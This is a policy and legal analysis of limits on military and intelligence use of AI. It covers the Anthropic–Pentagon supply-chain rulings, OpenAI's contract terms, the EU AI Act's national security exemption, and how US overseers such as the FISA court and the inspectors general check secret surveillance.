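The decision depended on the word "manipulate". Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. He had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future Claude would refuse work the department considered authorised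 and necessary.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the majority dealt with the other objections. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. It held that giving Anthropic a chance to respond afterwards was enough, given the need to act quickly. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, since the department had kept pursuing a deal during Anthropic's years of public advocacy.

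Henderson would have limited "otherwise manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She argued that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Her reading leaves the Pentagon many ways to drop a supplier, while the majority's reading is hard to limit. National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government access, and one that can send updates could "manipulate" its own product. Nearly every modern software supplier can do one or the other. The Pentagon must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work, but this is a weak safeguard if judges accept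 the wish for a clean break as sufficient.

### How both rulings can stand

| Measure | Position after the two rulings |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked |
| Section 3252 designation | Cancelled |
| Section 4713 designation | In force, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department |

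Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, because an "adversary" who "subverts" a system must be hostile, while a "person" who "manipulates" a product, the wording of the broader law, need not be. The Pentagon therefore achieved under the broader law what it could not do under the narrower one. This resembles using one power to get around the limits on another, but Hegseth signed both designations on the same day and did not turn to the broader law after losing under the narrower one.

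The two courts examined different orders, so both judgments can be valid law, but their findings on Hegseth's motive are harder to reconcile. As well as the government-wide ban and the boycott, Lin found retaliation in the Section 3252 designation, which Hegseth made at the same time as the order before the other court, over the same dispute and with much the same practical aim. It is therefore hard to argue that anger explains only the ban and the boycott, while the contract dispute explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude.

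They also differ on due process. In August, the Washington appeals court had required the government to give notice before labelling Hesai a Chinese military company, and Lin cited that ruling in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic now argues that the September decision conflicts with the court's own precedents. On 13 October it asked for a rehearing, if necessary before the full court (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Its supporters included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

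While the request was still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases is a small sample, but the majority's broad definition gives the other judges a reason to reconsider.

In the meantime, contractors have to work out what the surviving ban covers. It applies to products used "as part of the performance of the contract", and National Law Review asks whether that includes an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports defence work. Some contractors may drop Anthropic altogether to be safe. If enough do, their choices will partly recreate the boycott that Lin blocked.

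### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said it had almost the same red lines, including mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, but that it had accepted the "all lawful" formula and protected those red lines by other means. The models would run in the cloud behind safeguards that OpenAI controlled, and staff with security clearances would stay involved. The contract barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Days later, after criticism, OpenAI announced an added clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

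In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost a customer, but the two companies' terms did differ. Anthropic's restriction on weapons applied regardless of Pentagon policy, while OpenAI's applied only where existing rules already required a human, so it added a contractual remedy more than a new limit. OpenAI maintained that its contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing, so a later policy change would not loosen them. If so, the clause would at least preserve that policy for as long as the contract lasts.

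OpenAI kept more power than Anthropic in one respect. It runs its safeguards on a cloud service and can change them, whereas Anthropic could not change a copy of Claude on a classified network. Under Katsas's definition, OpenAI's safeguards could just as easily be called manipulation. The Pentagon has not treated them that way, which suggests that it objected mainly to a supplier refusing to sign, rather than to a supplier being technically able to interfere.

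### The rules agencies set for themselves

Supplier terms would matter less if agencies had strict rules of their own. In 2024, Biden issued a memorandum on AI, NSM-25, and a framework that listed prohibited and high-impact uses of AI in national security. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not remove humans from steps critical to a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if it was rigorously tested and supervised by trained staff.

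High-impact uses were allowed only after a risk assessment and testing, and only with human oversight. They included using biometrics alone to track a person in real time for military action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist.

In NSPM-11, which he signed on 5 June 2026, Trump relied instead on the duty of commanders and agency heads to keep AI use lawful. Under Biden's framework, an officer who wanted software to guess detainees' political views from their faces could look up the practice and find it forbidden. With only a duty to act lawfully, the officer would have to ask a lawyer, whose advice might be secret and might differ from one agency to the next. But a duty also covers uses that a list of prohibitions leaves out.

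Biden's memorandum mainly addressed how agencies might misuse AI models, while Trump's also addressed how suppliers might disrupt agencies' work. Trump's instruction to stop companies from switching off mission systems would have changed little for Claude on the Pentagon's networks, because Anthropic could not switch it off there. The instruction matters more for models that run on a company's own servers. Government action can also interrupt access, as the Commerce Department's directive reportedly did for NSA analysts a week later.

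Neither court questioned that an agency can end a contract if it cannot accept the supplier's conditions. Termination loses the supplier one customer, but a designation also affects its role in other companies' defence work. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent. Any company that acts on principle risks losing a contract, but it needs much more courage or wealth to risk the rest of its customers. Anthropic has a reported valuation of more than $900 billion, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how a smaller supplier would act.

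A separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. The Pentagon has never banned these weapons, and it left the meaning of "appropriate" open. It is under orders to update the directive, and the 2023 text applies until then.

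Each of these limits has somebody who can set it aside:

| Limit | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's two restrictions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's contract terms | OpenAI and the Pentagon together |
| NSM-25's prohibited uses | The President |
| NSM-25's safeguards for high-impact uses | The agency's own chief AI officer, by waiver |
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary of Defense, if the military need is urgent |
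| A statute | Congress |

A power to waive rules can be justified, because following an absolute rule in an emergency can get people killed. But under the agency rules, the official who grants a waiver works for the agency requesting it. Anthropic, by contrast, grants exceptions from outside the government. The NSA reportedly obtained some for Mythos, but nobody has published the terms of Anthropic's exceptions.

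### Limits that survive without suppliers or a new statute

Both courts decided how far the Pentagon may go against a company that refuses to help with mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Neither decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for those purposes. After the Washington ruling, a supplier can still write restrictions on these uses into its terms, but the Pentagon can exclude it for building them into the model. Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, so no judge has ruled on whether he could have.

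The law of war applies to an armed drone whichever AI model it uses. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. These rules do not require a person to approve each target. In American practice, that safeguard comes mostly from commanders' own caution and from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress.

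The Fourth Amendment and the intelligence statutes restrict how agencies search and intercept, but they protect people much less when an agency uses a model to combine records it already holds lawfully. Amodei's restriction was meant to address this gap. For example, an agency that has bought location data on a city's phones might ask a model to list everyone who attended two protests and a mosque. Biden's list of prohibited uses included tracking people solely for exercising their rights, but an official might describe the purpose as counterterrorism, and a lawyer inside the agency would then decide whether the request was lawful.

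A supplier can also still refuse to sell. Refusal gave Anthropic some leverage while the Pentagon depended on Claude for its classified work, but Michael has promised that the Pentagon will never again be "single-threaded with any one model", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Using several suppliers is sensible procurement, but it also means that one company's refusal will rarely stop a use it objects to. Unless all eight companies with agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks insisted on the same restriction, officials could move the work to a supplier that did not.

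The executive branch sets most limits on military and intelligence use of AI by default. It has a strong claim to command operations, and a company that cannot see how its model is used is poorly placed to supervise a war. But the argument that elected officials should set the limits supports general rules made by Congress at least as well as it supports decisions by the officials who want to use the technology. Congress has so far left the rules on autonomous weapons to the Pentagon.

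## National security exemptions in European law

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a general statute on AI, the AI Act of 2024. It bans some practices, such as scraping photographs from the internet to build face-recognition databases, and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses in areas like hiring, policing and border control. But it does not apply to military, defence or national security uses. People can lose their liberty or their lives through mistakes in these uses, and they may never learn that software was involved.

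The national security exemption in the EU's AI Act is possible because the EU has only the powers its member states gave it by treaty. It regulates AI largely through its power over the single market, so the Act treats AI mainly as a product that companies sell across borders. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state alone. A government can therefore accept common rules for recruitment software but refuse them for its intelligence service.

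### How the exemption entered the Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, excluded only military systems. National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the European Union, added national security to the exclusion. They had tried much the same wording earlier in 2021 in a proposed law on the privacy of communications, after the EU's highest court had ruled against them on surveillance, according to Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). The Council settled its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, as European Sources Online records. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 did not exclude national security, but it accepted the exclusion in the compromise that December.

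It is less clear which governments pressed hardest for the exemption. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* reports that governments worked to weaken the Act's safeguards and that France played a key role. This claim covers the security provisions as a whole, so France probably supported this exemption, but the claim does not prove that France led the push for it. Lawmakers left the exemption unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

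### Article 2(3) and Recital 24, phrase by phrase

Under Article 2(3) of the final text of the EU's AI Act, published by the Council of the European Union, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whichever body they entrust with the work. The article also excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are sold, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

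"In so far" ties the exclusion to a particular activity, so the Act can apply to the same software in one office but not in another. "With or without modification" means that the exclusion covers even unmodified commercial software when an agency uses it for national security.

The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the AI Act's national security exemption, and it restricts suppliers more than agencies. A contractor that sells a tool only to an intelligence service has no duties under the Act, but if it also offers the tool to the police, it must make the tool comply. Recital 24 of the preamble, which explains the exemption, confirms this and lets the intelligence service keep using the shared tool without following the Act.

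The EU AI Act's national security exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it depends on the purpose of the work, not on who does it. A private company that analyses intercepted messages for a spy agency is exempt. But if the agency itself used AI to choose between applicants for a job in its canteen, that would be hard to call a national security purpose, and the Act's rules on hiring software should apply.

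The last sentence of Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act covers systems that nobody has put on the EU market. If an American agency runs such a system and sends the results to a European partner, the Act does not apply as long as the partner uses them only for military, defence or national security purposes.

Under Recital 24, a system built for national security comes under the Act if somebody uses it "temporarily or permanently" for other purposes, including law enforcement and public security, and whoever does so should ensure it complies. Judges use recitals to interpret the law, but recitals impose no duties of their own, so this rule depends on the word "exclusively" in the article itself.

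### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 countries, including Britain and Turkey, that is separate from the EU and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature, and countries outside Europe can also join that treaty. The treaty's national security clause, Article 3(2), differs from the EU's in three ways.

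A state "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to national security work, but may choose to. The exemption covers activities "related to" the protection of national security interests. This is looser than the EU's "exclusively", because a border database used mostly for immigration might still be related to national security. Unlike the EU's exemption, the clause requires exempt activities to be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and to respect the state's democratic institutions. A further paragraph excludes national defence from the treaty altogether.

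*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) describes a narrower draft from December 2023, which exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests. The final text omits the word "essential". The human rights condition adds little for European states, which already had those obligations, but makes it harder to argue that the exemption suspends them.

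### The case for leaving security to the states

Governments can argue that other laws still bind their agencies when the AI Act exempts them. Constantino and van der Linden give the Dutch intelligence service as an example. It may use data and algorithms only to protect national security and the democratic order, and its governing statute requires accurate data and trustworthy models. These duties resemble the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and human oversight, so applying the Act as well might add paperwork without improving protection.

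Secrecy is another reason for the exemption, as it is for the NSA's classified benchmark. A supplier of high-risk AI has to keep detailed technical documents and show them to a regulator, which could expose how a tool recognises a spy's travel patterns.

The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for national security. Governments may interfere with private life to protect national security, but only if the interference is provided for by law and necessary in a democratic society. In 2021, almost eight years after the applicants went to court, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had lacked adequate safeguards. Although the court can correct a surveillance regime, it can't test an AI model before an agency uses it.

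The Dutch example also shows the weakness of relying on national law, because another member state may have a vaguer statute or a record of ignoring it. Constantino and van der Linden conclude that the EU should have set common rules for intelligence agencies. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), written by a Slovenian campaign group, points out that the treaty does not require a complete exclusion. Lawmakers could therefore have chosen a narrower remedy, keeping a few bans and leaving everything else to the states.

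### A term without an agreed boundary

No EU statute, including the AI Act, defines national security. The EU's Court of Justice has described it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society from serious destabilisation, for example by terrorists. But Vogiatzoglou notes that EU law defines public security, which the Act covers, in much the same terms. The Court distinguishes the two by degree, treating threats to national security as graver and more specific than the general and permanent risk of disorder or serious crime.

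A judge can use that distinction when reviewing a past operation, but it is much less useful to a company that has to decide which category its product falls into before selling it. The line is also blurred in practice because intelligence services and police forces work together, and some police forces have their own intelligence units.

Private suppliers benefit from this uncertainty. The exemption covers the Act's bans as well as its paperwork requirements. The Act bans companies from selling software in the EU that guesses people's religion or politics from their faces, unless they sell it exclusively for national security. President Biden's 2024 framework barred American security agencies from making such guesses. In Europe, any similar limit would have to come from national law, data protection law or human rights law.

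Vogiatzoglou doubts that many suppliers will use the exemption, since a product for intelligence services alone has few customers and it may be cheaper to build one version that complies. This is plausible for general analysis software, but less so for spyware and similar products, whose makers have always depended on a few government buyers.

### What the Court of Justice held on private companies

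The EU's Court of Justice decided two cases on 6 October 2020. In *Privacy International*, British ministers had ordered telecoms companies to hand over records of everybody's communications to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies keep such records for all their customers. Governments argued that EU law did not apply, because the purpose was national security.

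The Court disagreed. It held that a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a measure from EU law, and that EU privacy law covers what telecoms companies do with customers' data even when a government orders it. The law excludes only measures that states carry out themselves, without placing duties on these companies. The Court ruled that Britain could not require companies to transfer data indiscriminately. A government could order companies to keep everyone's records only while it faced a serious threat that was "genuine and present or foreseeable", for a limited time, and subject to review by a court or an independent body.

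The French case also involved something close to AI, because French law let the government make companies use algorithms to search their customers' data for signs of terrorism. The Court allowed this under the same condition, that there was a serious threat. It also required the criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person to check each match before anyone acted on it.

The law that applies to AI can therefore depend on who collects the data and runs the model. If a government orders a phone company to run a model over its customers' calls, EU privacy law applies to the company, even if the AI Act does not. If an intelligence service intercepts the calls itself and runs the same model on its own computers, mostly national law applies. Many cases fall between the two. Vogiatzoglou argues that data protection law still applies to an agency's analysis if a private company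 originally collected the data. That law clearly covers the company's transfer of the data, but the rulings give less support for extending it to everything the agency does afterwards.

Vogiatzoglou also argues that Article 2(3) itself contradicts the Court's case law, because it exempts companies as well as agencies, and that the case law should prevail. However, the Court was interpreting privacy laws that already covered telecoms companies. It did not hold that every EU statute must cover every company that works for a spy agency, and lawmakers are normally free to leave something unregulated. Judges are therefore more likely to interpret "exclusively" and "national security" strictly than to strike the exemption down. The Court has not yet ruled on the question.

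### One tool, three users

Suppose a company builds a tool that links phone, travel and payment records and ranks people by how closely they resemble members of a terrorist network. An intelligence service buys the tool and later lends it to the police for a drugs investigation. The company then sells it to a border agency.

| Step | AI Act | Other rules | Main overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service tracks terrorists | Does not apply | National intelligence law; European Convention on Human Rights; EU privacy law for companies ordered to supply records | The national intelligence overseer |
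| Police investigate drug dealers | Applies; profiling suspects is high-risk | EU directive on police data; national criminal procedure | The data protection authority, and the courts |
| Border agency screens travellers | Applies; assessing travellers' risk is high-risk | EU data protection law | The data protection authority, or the European Data Protection Supervisor for an EU agency |

The hardest step to supervise is an intelligence service's loan of an AI tool to the police. Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, the police must make the tool comply with the Act, but the service may have classified the documents that describe how the company trained and tested it. If the service refuses to share them, the police cannot comply and should return the tool. The police also cannot use the tool to rank a city's residents by how likely they are to commit a crime, because the Act bans such predictions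 when they are based solely on profiling. They may use it to help assess a suspect whom objective evidence already connects to a drug ring.

The wording of the Act counts against police who claim to be exempt from these rules because they borrowed the tool to stop a bombing, which they regard as national security. The Act allows police to use live facial recognition against a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack", with approval from a judge or independent authority. That provision would have little purpose if all police work against terrorism were already exempt.

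When the company sells to the border agency, it becomes responsible for compliance as the "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market. The original intelligence service remains exempt for its own use. The Act covers only affected people located in the EU, so it does not protect a traveller who is still abroad, though data protection law may help.

Fresh testing at this step matters because a tool can be useful to one agency and nearly useless to the next. Say that it catches 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent people. The intelligence service runs it on 500 associates of known terrorists, of whom 50 are plotters. It flags 45 of them and about 5 innocent people, so nine in ten flags are right. The border agency runs it on a million travellers, who also include 50 plotters:

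*correct flags = 45 ÷ (45 + 0.01 × 999,950) ≈ 0.0045*

Fewer than one flag in 200 is right, and about 10,000 innocent people face questioning.

Most of the duties in the second and third steps are not yet in force. In the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as policing and border control, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Until then, the police and the border agency must follow the Act's bans and data protection law, but not the detailed requirements for high-risk systems.

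### Lighter rules for police and border agencies

The Act applies to police and migration authorities but gives them concessions that most other users lack. Suppliers and authorities register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public can't read. People often have no right under the Act to know that police are using AI on them. According to Statewatch, the data protection authorities that supervise these systems are badly short of money, and police can restrict the information that supervisors exchange.

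European law bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each use needs prior approval, but in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. EDRi objects that the conditions are much looser for searching recorded footage, so police could film a protest and identify the participants afterwards.

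Police lobbied for some of these concessions. According to a document obtained by Statewatch, lobbying by the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, led to "important changes in the Council position", including on biometrics and on publishing which systems police use. The group had an interest in exaggerating its influence, but the final Act contains the concessions it wanted. Lawmakers also gave large EU migration and police databases until the end of 2030 to comply.

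Even weak rules of this kind give a regulator the authority to investigate when it suspects the police of breaking them, whereas it has no authority under the Act over activities that fall under the national security exemption in Article 2(3).

### General-purpose models

Article 2's exclusion for national security mentions only "AI systems", meaning finished tools, while its exclusions for scientific research mention "AI systems or AI models". This difference suggests that lawmakers did not exempt the underlying general-purpose models, though no court has confirmed this reading.

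If a French developer sells a general-purpose AI model to businesses across Europe and the French army builds a targeting tool on it, the tool is exempt from the EU's AI Act. The developer still has to document the model for the Commission's AI Office and, if the model is among the most capable, test it for serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can examine the model's capabilities, but it can't ask the army how the tool uses the model.

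The duties begin when a developer puts a model on the EU market. They would probably not cover a version that a developer trains for one intelligence service and never offers to anyone else. The AI Office might then be able to examine the public version of a model but not the more capable or less restricted one.

### What governments have claimed so far

The clearest recorded case of a government citing national security to keep an algorithm from outsiders concerns BOSCO, a program Spain introduced in 2017 to decide who qualified for help with electricity bills. The campaign group Civio asked for its source code in 2018, and the government refused on national security grounds. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) recounts that Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025 and ordered the government to provide access. The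 government made its claim before the AI Act existed, so it did not rely on Article 2(3). The case still shows that officials can interpret national security very broadly, and that correcting them through the courts can take seven years.

France openly uses algorithms for national security. A 2015 law allowed intelligence agencies to use them to search communications data for signs of terrorism, and a 2024 law added a trial for foreign interference. Parliament's intelligence committee called such interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat". That description is hard to reconcile with a national security justification, because the Court's case law treats a general and permanent risk as a matter of public security. Prabu and Wisniak do not report that France has formally relied on Article 2(3) for these programmes, although it seems to cover them. The government justified the AI cameras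 at the 2024 Paris Olympics on grounds of public security, which does not qualify for the exemption.

Hungary's use of the exemption is only suspected. The government outlawed participation in Pride events and used facial recognition against protesters, according to Prabu and Wisniak, who work for a group that wants the Commission to take Hungary to court. They acknowledge that Hungary had not invoked national security by February 2026. If police identified marchers live, they probably broke the Act's ban, since attending a march is not among the serious crimes in its exceptions. The government could not excuse that breach by invoking national security later unless national security had been the operation's real purpose at the time.

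Governments do not have to notify anyone when they rely on Article 2(3), so the lack of a confirmed case in these three countries is weak evidence that their governments have not used the exemption.

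## Whether existing overseers can check secret uses of AI

Even where the AI Act's national security exemption keeps regulators out, intelligence services usually still answer to overseers with access to secrets, such as special courts, inspectors general and parliamentary committees. Defenders of security leadership say this secret oversight already works. On surveillance, for example, AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that American officials say they have taken corrective measures to reduce improper searches. A critic in Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) says that nobody can independently verify the compliance record and that the oversight bodies "have been deliberately disabled". Most of the evidence on both claims concerns surveillance databases, because overseers have examined those for decades and AI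 for only a few years.

### What an overseer needs

If an intelligence service uses a model to decide whose messages its analysts read first, an overseer needs access to the model's rankings and to records of who used them. It needs enough technical skill to judge whether the rankings are sound, and enough independence to report flaws without being dismissed or losing its budget. It also needs the power to stop or correct the ranking, or at least a reliable way to get someone else to do so.

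Overseers need access to an AI system before they can check it, and governments can refuse that access even to official bodies. Serbia's equality commissioner asked to see an algorithm that helps decide who receives social benefits, after complaints that it could discriminate against Roma. The government refused on national security grounds, according to Prabu and Wisniak.

| Body | Access | Technical skill | Independence | Power to stop or correct |
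|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Their own agency's records; can subpoena companies' documents | Varies by office | President can dismiss them | Recommend |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Agency records on counterterrorism | Included a computer scientist until 2025 | In dispute in court | Recommends |
| US surveillance court | Mostly what the government submits | Can appoint outside experts | Judges with life tenure | Can refuse or limit yearly approval |
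| US intelligence committees | Briefings, documents, subpoenas | Small staffs | Elected | Laws and funding |
| Canada's review agency | Everything except cabinet secrets | Own staff | Members serve fixed terms | Recommends |
| Dutch review committee (CTIVD) | Direct access to the services' systems | Own technical staff | Independent by law | Binding in complaints and some cyber operations |
| Dutch approval board (TIB) | Requests to use intrusive powers | A technical member | Independent by law | Can block a request |
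| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Warrant applications and inspections | Technology Advisory Panel | Senior judge | Can refuse warrants |
| UK parliamentary committee | Secret material, unless ministers withhold it | Small staff | Members of Parliament | Recommends |
| EU data protection supervisor | Data that EU bodies hold | Own technical staff | Independent by law | Can order deletion |

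In the United States, access to information and the power to refuse are divided among several oversight bodies. The surveillance court can refuse an application but gets most of its information from the applicant, while inspectors general see far more but can only make recommendations. These bodies rely on one another, so if one fails, the others become less effective.

### The removals of January 2025

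On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Federal law requires a President to give Congress thirty days' notice and a detailed reason for each dismissal, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken this law, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors general because Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later.

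Trump broke the rule, and the court's finding did not reverse the dismissals. The offices stayed open, and their staff could continue audits under acting heads, but successors had reason to fear that an unwelcome report might get them dismissed too. NSPM-11 relies on commanders' duty to use AI lawfully, and the Pentagon's inspector general would be the obvious person to check whether they do.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which advises on the privacy effects of counterterrorism programmes, has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. On 21 January 2025 a White House official told its Democratic members to resign within two days. They refused, and Trump dismissed them, which left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only active member, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board lost its quorum and, with the dismissal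 of the computer scientist Edward Felten, much of its technical skill.

Felten and Travis LeBlanc sued, claiming that the dismissals served only to deny the board a quorum and to stop Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy. Judge Reggie Walton reinstated them in May 2025, holding that Congress had implicitly protected board members from dismissal without cause. An appeals court suspended his order on 1 July, according to Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The appeals judges thought the government would probably win, because the President can normally dismiss senior officers at will unless a statute clearly protects them.

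The court then held the case until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the dismissal of a federal trade commissioner. According to Townhall's *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings* (2026), the Supreme Court held that Presidents may remove the heads of independent agencies at will. The ruling made the two members' case harder but did not end it. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that their lawyer argued in November 2026 that Congress had shown it intended to keep the board independent when it moved the board out of the President's office and deleted a clause from the board's statute.

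Critics are right that Trump disabled the board by dismissing the members, whether or not judges decide he had the power to do so. But he did not disable the surveillance court, which went on finding breaches, or the inspector general of the Justice Department, whom he did not dismiss in January 2025. The inspector general's office later examined the FBI's use of the largest surveillance database.

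### How the surveillance court found the FBI's improper searches

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. If a target in Istanbul exchanges messages with a cousin in Ohio, the cousin's messages go into the database too, and the FBI can then search for the cousin's name without a warrant.

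Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews the rules agencies follow when they choose targets and handle what they collect. It does not approve each target or search. Justice Department lawyers check samples of the FBI's searches against the rules and report breaches to the court.

This arrangement has found breaches on a very large scale. In March 2017 the FBI ran more than 70,000 searches on people who needed access to its buildings, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. Locke Step recounts in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that, in an April 2022 opinion, the court counted more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches on people arrested at the George Floyd protests and on 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Nobody outside the government could have produced these numbers. They are good evidence that people with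 access to secret systems can find abuses, including ones that embarrass their own department.

They are also evidence of how slowly the findings travel.

| Breach | When the court dealt with it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70,000 searches in March 2017 | October 2018 | October 2019 |
| Over 278,000 improper searches, mostly in 2020 and early 2021 | April 2022 | May 2023 |
| Uncounted searches through a filtering tool, found in August 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 |
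| Problems with tools for processing messages | March 2026 | A newspaper report in April 2026; opinion still secret in late October |

Correcting the problems took longer than detecting them. In 2018 the court objected that the FBI did not separately track searches for Americans or record its reasons for them. The FBI at first defended its practice, as Lawfare describes, and changed it only after losing an appeal in 2019. Yet the large wave of improper searches came after that. Congress did not write the FBI's approval procedures into law until April 2024, seven years after the 70,000 searches.

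From 2018 to 2024, the FBI needed a warrant to read Americans' messages from the database in certain criminal investigations. Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center, which favours a general warrant rule, testified that the FBI never complied. The surveillance court kept renewing the programme throughout those years. The court's main sanction is to refuse approval, which would also have cut off intelligence on foreign targets, and judges are understandably reluctant to impose a penalty so disproportionate to the offence.

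Officials can nevertheless point to a steep fall in searches. The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a drop of 94 per cent, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Most of the drop came before or soon after the 2024 law, which suggests that pressure from the court and the Justice Department had worked, if slowly. The totals include both lawful and unlawful searches, so they do not show the rate of violations. Searches also rose by about a third in 2025, from 5,518 the year before, though the intelligence director's office wrote that they had "slightly increased".

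The 2024 figure may also be too low. According to the Brennan Center, Justice Department reviewers discovered in August of that year that the FBI was running a "filtering" tool that let staff search for Americans, and the FBI did not count or track those searches. An analyst who filtered a target's messages by an American contact's name saw much the same material as one who typed the name into the search box, but the FBI counted only the second search. Nothing suggests that the tool used AI, but it is still the closest American precedent for overseeing AI in intelligence work, because new software changed how people searched and the counting rules no longer covered what they did.

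### The opinion of March 2026 and the lapse of Section 702

When the court renewed the programme on 17 March 2026, it also objected to the tools that agencies had created for analysts to process messages. The opinion is secret, so The American Prospect (2026) cites a New York Times report for this. Senator Ron Wyden, who has read the opinion, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish it by 15 May, and the administration refused, according to Wyden (2026).

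The committee could therefore see the finding but could not get the executive to release it. Wyden had to describe the abuses in a classified letter, which senators and cleared staff could read in a secure office. Senate rules let the Senate publish secrets over a President's objection, but only if a majority is willing to do so. In 2025, the intelligence director's office published that year's opinion, with redactions, after about six months (ODNI, 2025). The wait for this finding had passed seven months by late October 2026, and Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct, though no court has ruled on that accusation.

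Outside groups face similar delays. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which sued for records of the FBI's non-compliance, complains that the bureau finished reviewing them five days after a judge's order and then held them for more than two weeks. A delay of that length can matter when Congress is about to vote. The bureau also withheld 14 pages entirely.

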